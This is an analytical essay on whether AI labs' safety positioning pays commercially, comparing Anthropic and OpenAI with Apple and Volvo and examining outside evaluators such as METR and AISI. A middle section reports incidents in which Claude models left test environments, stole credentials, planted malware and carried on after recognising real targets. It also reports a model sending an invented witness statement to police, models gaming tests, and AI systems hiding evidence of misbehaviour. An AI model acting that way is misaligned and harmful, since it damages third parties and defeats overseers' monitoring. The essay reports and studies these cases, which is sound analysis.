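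Shomair was right that the commercials mocked something OpenAI had publicly ruled out. Viewers wouldn't take them literally, so they weren't a fraud like Volvo's crushed-car ad, but a viewer could easily conclude that ChatGPT's answers were for sale. Anthropic's more serious argument is that advertising, once a company introduces it, tends to spread into revenue targets and product design. That is plausible, and Google's search pages are an obvious example. But Anthropic left itself room to change, promising only to be "transparent about our reasons" if it needs to revisit its decision against advertising.

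OpenAI's defence is that advertising pays for access. Shomair said that the company's mission "actually requires" an advertising business, because far more people will use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. The two companies differ on this, and Anthropic's position isn't obviously better. A student who can't afford a subscription may prefer a more capable assistant with ads to a less capable one without them.

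### Whether consumers cared

Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January 2026 to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and its daily users rose 11% after the Super Bowl. AdExchanger credits the commercials. They probably helped, but the download figures compare an ordinary month with the best day of the next, and Anthropic also released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February. Any company that advertises at the Super Bowl expects some new customers, so the increase doesn't show that people specifically wanted an assistant without advertising.

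Claude remained a small consumer product. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites an Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. ChatGPT kept growing and had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, six months after it introduced ads. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish those measures. The growth is better evidence than OpenAI's statement, though ChatGPT might have grown faster without ads, and most of its users weren't seeing any yet.

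*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users of the free version can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. Their choices could show how much people dislike advertising, because refusing ads means giving up messages. Refusing tracking on an iPhone requires no such sacrifice, so a high refusal rate shows only that people prefer privacy when they give up nothing for it. If OpenAI published the share of users who turn off ads, that figure would be much more informative than another opinion poll.

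### What the advertising pledge costs

Anthropic gives up very little revenue by refusing advertisements. ChatGPT's advertising earned $1 billion a year from a little over a billion weekly users, or about $1 each. In Emarketer's American forecast, Claude has 15% as many users as ChatGPT. If that ratio held worldwide, which is probably too generous, advertising at the same rate would earn Anthropic about $150 million a year, or around 0.2% of its revenue at its third-quarter pace.

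Giving up advertising would cost OpenAI between 1.4% and 2.5% of its revenue, six to eleven times the share it would cost the other lab. The comparable difference between Meta and Apple was about a hundredfold, so the business-model gap between the two labs is, for now, much narrower than the one that protected Apple.

The gap will probably widen. New Street Research, an analyst firm, expects commercial chats on ChatGPT to increase about eightfold by 2030, according to Digiday, though it thinks it may have overestimated what advertisers pay per click. OpenAI also needs the money more than Anthropic does. Its losses deepened in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic made a small operating profit, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. By August, OpenAI had extended advertising to Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries. A Romanian newspaper report,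 Monitorul de Galati's *ChatGPT introduce reclame în 44 de țări*, describes a partnership to sell ChatGPT ads in 44 more markets.

Anthropic's temptation would also grow. Meta earns more than $50 a year from each person who uses its apps daily. If chatbots ever reached $50 per user, the same hypothetical Claude audience would be worth $7.5 billion a year, or about 11% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, and refusing that money would be a real sacrifice.

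Apple's history has so far been a good guide to this contrast. It predicts that a company paid directly by its customers will make the promise, and that rivals who want advertising money won't match it. Apple's history also suggests examining how the company defines its promise. Anthropic rules out advertisers' influence but says it is interested in letting Claude handle purchases for users. The pledge doesn't specify whether Anthropic would take a commission on them. A commission would give Anthropic an interest in what people buy even without advertising, much as Apple collected money from App Store sales while it restricted other companies' tracking.

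Anthropic argues that advertising rewards companies for keeping people engaged, but charging by use also creates an incentive, because Anthropic earns more from businesses that pay for each word Claude processes when Claude is long-winded. With flat-fee subscribers, by contrast, each extra message costs Anthropic money. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations have already cut back because of usage costs.

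Anthropic's pledge not to show advertisements has less to do with its success than the publicity suggests, because OpenAI doesn't show them to business customers either. The labs differ on advertising only in the consumer market, where Anthropic earns the smaller part of its revenue.

The pledge protects a user's attention and, to some extent, her data, but it does not address catastrophic risk. A model without advertisements can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers just as well as one with them.

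### Why businesses buy Claude

Daniela Amodei argues that businesses want safe models for their own reasons. In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), she said that no company wishes Claude would invent more facts or produce more harmful answers, and that until recently safety and commercial success were "100% in alignment". Her argument doesn't show that businesses would accept a less capable or more expensive model to get safety.

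The most direct evidence that some would comes from Salesforce, a business software company. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors. These customers have strict duties to protect records, so it makes sense that they would care most. But Johnston was describing other people's reasons, and Salesforce had invested in Anthropic. The customers also seem to have wanted buyer safety, since a hospital worried about security is mainly worried about its own patients' records.

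inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a piece by an investment firm, goes further. It claims that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and health care, where buyers screen suppliers' governance. The firm doesn't name a buyer or a purchasing rule. Including defence is odd, since the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. A formal rule that gave suppliers credit for a frontier safety framework would be strong evidence for the premise that buyers will pay for safety. This is only an investor's claim that such screening happens.

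Market share estimates are easier to find, but they don't explain why people buy. Menlo Ventures published survey data in 2025 that gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures, saying it had more than a million business customers. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp provides corporate payment cards, so its data cover actual spending, but only by its own customers. Anthropic may have taken the lead because buyers trust it, or because its models write better code.

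Coding explains much more of named customers' choices. Figma, a design software company, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models. It picked Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps, and its head of AI products told Kahn that the code from Anthropic's models was "consistently impressive". Figma kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, started using Claude in its office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drug company Novo Nordisk compared many models before building a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

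Figma buys from Anthropic for code and from OpenAI and Google for other features, which suggests that it didn't choose its suppliers mainly for safety. Anthropic's reputation for caution is the same for every task, but the quality of its models varies. Figma may still have checked all three labs for safety first and found them all good enough. In that case, safety matters a lot as a minimum standard, but a lab gains very little by exceeding it.

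Distribution and an early start also helped Anthropic. Amazon, an investor, built Claude into the world's largest cloud service, so its customers could use the model where they already kept their data. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses.

Anthropic's growth rate is also hard to explain with safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that, according to the company's prospectus, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. These customers had already chosen Anthropic, so they presumably spent more because they found far more work for Claude to do, not because they had come to value its caution more.

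Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from nearly 150% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. The earlier rate is worked out from the half-year total, which gives revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', since users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, businesses moved their spending when the models changed, as buyers who pay for performance do. This isn't a clean test, because Anthropic's reputation for safety may also have changed that year. Its prospectus mentions cybersecurity incidents in which its AI acted on its own. thezvi also lists complaints about how long Anthropic keeps what customers send to one of its models. Those complaints suggest that customers care about protecting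 their own data, and that a safety-branded lab can lose business over it.

Price is the other big consideration. Kahn found that most businesses would pay extra for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks, but warned that this could change as models became more alike. Rob Thomas of IBM told him that a coding tool IBM was building would not be good enough without Claude, but would miss its price target if it used only Claude. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the danger of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Forrester advised Anthropic's customers to resist long contracts. Most of Anthropic's revenue is repeatable but not necessarily contractual, as a Morningstar analyst put it, so customers are free to switch if they get a better offer.

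An independent safety award raised a car model's sales in Texas by about 11%. If a reputation for safety did as much for Anthropic, it would account for about $3.5 billion of the company's $35 billion in sales in the year to September 2026. This is only a rough estimate, because there is no evidence that the percentage carries over from cars to software. But even if the effect were several times larger, most of Anthropic's sales would have other causes.

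Like Volvo, Anthropic probably has a minority of buyers who put safety first, mainly in banks and hospitals. But it has grown far beyond a niche, and most of that growth seems to come from how well its product writes software.

### The investors who came first

Safety sold earlier, and more clearly, to Anthropic's investors. Perrigo reports that some of the company's first money came from investors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative methods to try to do the most good. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Sam Bankman-Fried, later imprisoned for fraud, invested $500 million through his firm FTX. Effective altruists were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, so these investors probably valued preventing catastrophe itself, which a hospital buying a secure chatbot doesn't pay for.

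This group was unusual because a backer who wants the world to be safer can care about a lab's effect on everybody, while a business customer mostly cares about its own contract. By 2026 Anthropic was raising money from the stock market, where most investors want a return. Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics*, a post on his personal blog, that investors in 2021–2023 paid extra for Anthropic because there was no other safety-minded lab at the frontier, and that this premium should shrink. He doesn't estimate its size. He claims more broadly that safety no longer gives Anthropic a lasting advantage and is now "a constraint" that brings legal trouble, slower releases and fewer potential customers.

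### Why rivals could match the rest

Refusing advertisements costs OpenAI more than it costs Anthropic, but measures that protect the public from a dangerous model cost every lab that sells access to models in roughly the same way.

The main commercial drawback of safety positioning is delay. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that as models become more capable, the conflict between safety and sales "is about time". In 2026 Anthropic withheld its new Mythos-class model from most customers because it could be used for cyberattacks and others needed time to repair vulnerable software first. Amodei said that customers would all have loved to use it and that refusing them was uncomfortable. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic also told investors it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

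Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would add 10% to a lab's revenue and the lab holds it back for two months. The delay would cost the lab 10% of two months' revenue, or about 1.7% of a year's. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace, that would be about $1.1 billion. OpenAI would lose almost the same percentage, because nearly all its income also comes from people and businesses who pay to use its models. Neither company has another business large enough to offset the loss.

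| Promise | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to OpenAI | Cost to Google or Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advertising in the chatbot | Almost nothing | About 2% of revenue, probably more later | Part of the advertising they live on |
| Slower releases | Lost sales in its only large business | Much the same | Lost sales in a smaller part of the company |
| Heavier testing | A large bill that barely depends on the number of customers | Much the same | The same bill, spread over far more revenue |
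| Refused requests | Fees from the customers it turns away | Much the same | Much the same, but less important to the company |

For slower releases, the equivalent of Apple's advantage belongs to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, such as Google, because it can best afford to hold back a dangerous model. If only a tenth of Google's revenue depended on having the newest model (again an invented figure), the two-month delay would cost it less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The real figure may well be higher, because people might also leave Google's search engine for another company's chatbot. But nothing about Anthropic's business makes caution cheap for it and expensive for Google.

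Anthropic's finances may make caution harder. Its customers pay by use and can cut their spending as soon as a better model appears, while many of its own costs are fixed. It will soon owe xAI's owner alone about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could strain its ability to pay, according to NDTV Profit.

Volvo is a better guide here than Apple, because rival carmakers could copy its seat belt, so it had to rely on knowing more about crashes than they did. Anthropic may have a similar lead in knowledge. For example, it runs separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and a rival would need time to build equally good ones. This advantage lasts until the rival's engineers catch up or the rival decides the work is worth paying for.

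Anthropic's plans fit this division between promises that are easy to keep and those that are hard. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its competitors do, but will slow the development of more powerful models only if the whole industry does.

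## What a buyer can check about an AI lab's safety

Anthropic's promise to let outsiders inspect it matters because its customers can't inspect it themselves. A bank that wants the safest model has very little evidence to help it choose. The second premise, that buyers can tell which company is safer, holds fairly well for cars and partly for phones. It is weakest for AI, especially for the rare disasters that safety-branded labs talk about most.

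### Cars, phones and AI models

A car buyer has two kinds of evidence that don't come from the carmaker. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashes every model it tests in the same way, and governments count road deaths. Researchers can check the crash-test grades against the deaths, as the 2005 study of head-on collisions did. Deaths are also common enough to show a difference between models in a single year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people drive each of two models, and in one year 40 die in the first and 80 in the second. Luck usually moves counts of that size by only six to nine, so it would rarely explain the gap, though the cause could be the drivers rather than the cars.

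Outsiders can check part of a phone's privacy. Without the app makers' help, Oxford researchers comparing 1,759 iPhone apps could examine the code and record what data the apps sent from the phone. They couldn't follow the data once it reached a company's servers.

An AI customer can test ordinary quality. An insurer, for example, can run 500 old claims through Claude and a rival's model and count the mistakes. But that test doesn't show whether either model would help somebody make a virus or escape its developer's control. Ajeya Cotra works on such questions at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. She thinks the labs' claims are too vague for anybody to verify or disprove.

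### How long a clean record would have to be

Suppose each of a careful lab's models has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and each of a careless lab's models has a 2% chance. Both numbers are invented, and the example treats each model-year (one model in use for one year) as independent.

The careless lab gets through n model-years without a disaster with probability 0.98^n. By the usual 5% standard, a clean record rules out a 2% risk once that probability falls below 0.05:

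0.98^n < 0.05, so n must be at least 149

A lab with five models in use at once would take 30 years to accumulate 150 model-years, and even a clean record that long would not be very convincing. The careful lab would have one about 22% of the time and the careless lab about 5% of the time, so an observer who started at even odds should be only about 82% sure that the lab is the careful one. Reaching 95% would take about 290 clean model-years, and a lab whose true risk is 1% would manage that only about one time in 20.

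A statistician could compare labs by counting their disasters, rather than requiring a record with none. About 1,000 model-years of data would give a good chance of telling a careful lab from a careless one, but by then the careful lab would have caused about 10 disasters and the careless one about 20.

In practice the evidence is weaker, because labs replace their models every few months and one model's record may be little help in predicting the next one's. Models from the same lab also share training methods, so they could all fail for the same reason. A clean record is still useful, since 14 clean model-years would rule out a risk of 20% per model-year, but a buyer can't use it to tell apart two labs that are both fairly careful.

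Dario Amodei has told Congress that AI models resemble cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but lethal if badly designed. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this comparison disingenuous because he sees a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe. Whatever his motives, there is good reason to be wary of the comparison, because carmakers learned from millions of accidents and nobody can plan to learn about catastrophes that way.

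### What a buyer can read in late 2026

Without an accident record, a buyer depends on documents and testers. The lab writes its own system card. METR and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government's technology department, do most of the best-known outside testing. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. California law also requires disclosure.

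| Evidence | Who produces it | What it covers | Who can stop or cut publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card | The lab | One model's abilities and behaviour in the lab's chosen tests | The lab |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions | Anthropic, by veto in October 2026 and by redaction in November |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto, but can require narrow redactions |
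| AISI's tests | The British government | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and unauthorised behaviour | AISI chooses what to publish, and labs choose whether to supply a model |
| OpenAI's pilot assessments | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Separate parts of training, testing and monitoring | OpenAI can request redactions and restricts some findings |
| California's disclosure law | The lab, under threat of a fine | Plans for catastrophic risk and an assessment of each new model | The lab can black out trade secrets |

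California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. A large developer must disclose in its report on a new model how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law, as passed in 2025, doesn't require it to hire any. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

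### How independent the evaluators are

METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

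A buyer can learn more from that review than from most system cards. But METR can't always publish its reasons. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their work, though it removed nothing. Anthropic did cut a great deal from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

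According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument, but it leaves readers trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, though METR's is probably more trustworthy. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

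METR also discloses the pressures on it. It takes no fees for evaluations and is funded by donations, but the labs give it free access to their models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The labs couldn't veto the report, but any of them could have left the project without the public finding out. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

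It makes sense for an organisation that needs the labs to keep cooperating to avoid comparing them, but buyers want a comparison. The Insurance Institute can grade a Volvo against a Jeep because it doesn't need either company's goodwill. Of the 15 model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 involved the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anybody can download.

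AISI is backed by a government, but it still needs permission to test models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute might lose access to both companies' newest models. Anthropic had already said that nobody outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model, and the White House had reportedly asked both labs to wait for an American review. In October a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation again, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but didn't give the full list of models.

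AISI also often tests models with their safeguards switched off. This is the right way to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, but like a crash test without seat belts, it doesn't measure the safety of the product a customer buys.

The embedded teams should see much more. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks any redaction Anthropic requires is justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

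Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get large, rotating teams, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also work for the state, so the bank can't choose them.

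An evaluator may also have financial ties to the lab it evaluates. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators published an open letter against this kind of tie. Accenture may do an honest job, but if it reports no problems, a buyer can't tell whether these ties influenced the result, so she should give its approval less weight than METR's.

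OpenAI's pilots have narrower terms, and thezvi doesn't think they amount to what Sam Altman promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI can't ask Apollo to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believed they were fired for their contact with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

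### Three break-ins that nobody noticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had got onto the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations.

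The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to find hidden information on an imaginary company's network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that company to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but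 stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

If Daniela Amodei's crash-test analogy holds, customers will trust a company more for publishing an account like this. Anthropic deserves credit for it, because it is detailed and unflattering, and there was little sign that anybody would have found out otherwise, since the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

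The first break-in dates from April, but Anthropic didn't spot any of them until a rival's admission prompted it to look. It acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a closer reading of its records could have caught the problem earlier. Anthropic had failed to check whether its test machines were online, which is a worse failing for a lab that sells itself on careful testing than for a company that makes no such claim.

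Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models' values. This is fair for most of what happened, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued when it had enough information to stop. Anthropic also suggests that newer models may behave better, since only the newest stopped by itself, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight because each model faced a different test.

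The rate of six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, depends on how many of the test environments had a route to the internet and counts only what the search detected, so AI still lacks an accident rate. When Anthropic widened the search beyond hacking tests, it found more. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports Anthropic's October disclosure, which included a model that sent an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder to a police tip line. The police system filtered it out as spam. Anthropic cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

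Customers don't seem to have reacted much. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter, and two of those three months came after the disclosure. Growth slowed, but thezvi attributes this to the quality of the models, which explains it at least as well as the disclosure does. Investors still bought its shares in November. The clearest response on the buyers' side came from a law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, which told organisations that use AI agents that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

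Customers' silence is weak evidence, because big companies change suppliers slowly and rarely announce why. They also had no obviously safer supplier to switch to, since OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in of its own and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites a reported case at Meta. The victims weren't Anthropic's customers, and a leak of customers' own records would have been a much harder test of the brand.

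### When a test gives the wrong answer

Volkswagen sold diesel cars from 2008 to 2015 with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the test but mostly didn't on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The regulators' tests missed this even though their instruments worked and their staff followed the procedure. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

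An AI model could behave in a similar way without anybody planning it. Developers train models by rewarding good behaviour, but they can't reward what they don't check. A model may therefore learn to behave well only in situations that look like a check. Models can sometimes recognise tests because many of them are artificial. Cotra notes that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the labs' published tests.

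Volkswagen's engineers knew they had cheated on emissions tests, so investigators could question them and read their emails. An AI lab might not know that its model had faked good behaviour during testing. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. It wants outside evaluators who can tell when a model is faking, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

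Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in its hacking test. It first reasoned that uploading the booby-trapped software would be wrong if the internet was real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and uploaded it. When a model behaves differently in tests, a good result may not carry over to real use, and the model may do real damage while treating a real situation as a test.

Reading records of what models do in daily work is the equivalent of driving a car on ordinary roads. Anthropic found its break-ins in records of tests, and Apollo will look at OpenAI's internal use. This works only while the records are complete. In an October post, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their security systems.

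Safety tests also become less informative once products reach the top score. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Crash tests have the same limit, but cars that all pass have become safer, while a model that beats Zero Energy has become more dangerous. Testers then can't use Zero Energy to measure how much more dangerous it is.

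Even a fresh test measures only how a model behaves during that test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

### What an AI crash rating would need

A tester would have to run the same tests on every lab's models, publish the comparison, and get the products without asking the labs to produce a rating that buyers could use. This is nearly possible today for buyer safety. A consumer group could open ordinary accounts with every lab and grade the models on leaked secrets, invented facts and ignored instructions. The results would be limited but useful, and no lab could quietly withdraw from the tests.

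Catastrophic risk is much harder to check. Much of the danger comes from models that a lab uses internally before anybody can buy them, so a tester would need a legal right of entry. An insurer that covers data breaches might fund an AI rating, as car insurers fund crash tests. No insurer could cover an epidemic, so governments would probably have to pay for testing that kind of risk.

The most awkward question is whether to keep safety tests secret. The Insurance Institute publishes its procedures with little harm, because a carmaker that strengthens a frame to pass the test has usually strengthened it for real crashes too. A lab that knows the questions can train a model to answer them and change nothing else. AISI keeps its methods confidential because of the risk of manipulation, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Cotra, by contrast, wants evaluators to publish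 enough evidence for outsiders to judge their work. A rating body could keep its current tests secret and publish each one when it retires it, though frequent replacement would be expensive.

A rating would also need an honest count of incidents and a measure of how much the models were used. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers Anthropic's three break-ins in one entry in its database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but a list of cases isn't enough to calculate a rate. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so Anthropic's break-ins, which hurt nobody, would probably not count.

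Until such counts exist, an inspector could grade what labs do instead of how often they fail. Restaurant inspectors, for example, check fridge temperatures without waiting for someone to get food poisoning. An inspector of AI labs could check whether test machines are really offline, whether anyone reads the logs, and whether a lab can delay a release when its own testers object. Anthropic would have failed the check on test machines in June 2026.

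## Whether the protection reaches people other than the buyer

Even if a bank knew exactly how safe each AI lab was, it would have little reason to pay for safety that protects other people. A Volvo buyer pays to protect the people in her car, and an iPhone buyer pays to protect her own data. But most of the harm from a catastrophic AI failure would fall on people who never bought anything from the lab. The comparison with Apple and Volvo is weakest here, although cars have a smaller version of the same problem.

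### What a buyer will pay for

A buyer who cares only about herself will pay at most for the reduction in her own expected harm, which is the chance of the harm multiplied by how bad it would be for her. Society gains the reduction in everybody's expected harm. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* per customer, saves the customer *b* and saves other people *e*. Then:

- customers will pay for it if b ≥ c
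- it is worth having if b + e ≥ c

Suppose a safeguard costs $3 per customer, saves the customer $1 and saves other people $20. Society would gain $21 for a cost of $3. But if a lab added the safeguard and raised its price by $3, each customer would be paying $3 for something worth $1 to her, and she could switch to a rival that left it out. So competing labs would leave it out, even if everyone involved were honest and well informed. Economists call the $20 an externality, an effect on people outside the sale.

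The customer would just be willing to pay for the safeguard if she counted a stranger's loss as a tenth as important as her own. It would then be worth 3 to her, 1 for her own protection and 2 for the protection of strangers. Plenty of people are that generous with their own money. A purchasing department has less freedom to be generous because it spends shareholders' money, and businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

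A law could also solve the problem by requiring every lab to include the safeguard, so that nobody could save 3 by switching. Many customers who wouldn't pay for the safeguard on their own might vote for that law, because it would also protect them from the effects of other people's purchases.

The gap is much larger for catastrophes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster would kill 8 million people at random, and that a lab with 10 million customers could lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 800 lives on average, and about one of them would be a customer's, because the lab's customers are about one in 800 of the world's population. At $10.7 million per life, the official American value that Duong and Scott use in their work on car safety, the measure would be worth about $8.6 billion to the world and about $1 to each customer. A customer has little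 reason to pay even the dollar, because she would get almost the same protection if the other customers paid and she didn't.

### Heavy cars

Some of the safety that car buyers pay for makes other people less safe. If a 5,000-pound vehicle and a 2,500-pound one, each traveling at 30 miles per hour, collide head-on and lock together, they move at 10 miles per hour in the heavier one's direction. The heavier vehicle's velocity changes by 20 miles per hour and the lighter one's by 40, so the people in the lighter vehicle suffer a much more violent crash.

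*The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) estimated that replacing a million cars with light trucks kills an extra 34 to 93 car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists a year. For every fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoid, it estimated that at least 4.3 more happen to others. That ratio is uncertain. White's 2002 working paper put it at 2.6 for light trucks and only 0.44 for sport utility vehicles (SUVs), which would mean that SUVs prevented more fatal crashes for their own occupants than they caused for others. But the SUV figure is unreliable because the sample had only 16 crashes that killed somebody in an SUV.

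In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) used over ten million accident reports from eight American states and looked up each vehicle's weight from its identification number. They found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%; their 2011 working paper put the figure at 47%. Aggressive drivers may choose heavy vehicles, which could also explain the higher risk. The researchers therefore looked at weight differences that have little to do with the driver's character, such as those caused by the number of passengers in the striking vehicle, and got similar results.

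Their summary for ACCESS Magazine describes added weight as a "zero sum game", because the owner's gain in safety is about as large as the loss to the people she might hit. They also found that crashes between two heavy vehicles were no safer, on average, than crashes between two light ones. If so, a country where everybody buys a heavier car spends more on steel and fuel without saving lives. They put the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year, or $586 per vehicle. That figure compares the average new vehicle with a 1,850-pound minicar, an extreme alternative, so it probably overstates what a realistic policy could save.

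Volvo's own range had this problem. In tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme for new cars, the S60 saloon weighed 1,425 kilograms (Euro NCAP, 2001) and the XC90, a large SUV, weighed 2,115 kilograms (Euro NCAP, 2003), a difference of about 1,520 pounds. If the added risk to the other driver grows in proportion to the extra weight, a driver hit by the XC90 would be roughly 60–75% more likely to die than one hit by the S60.

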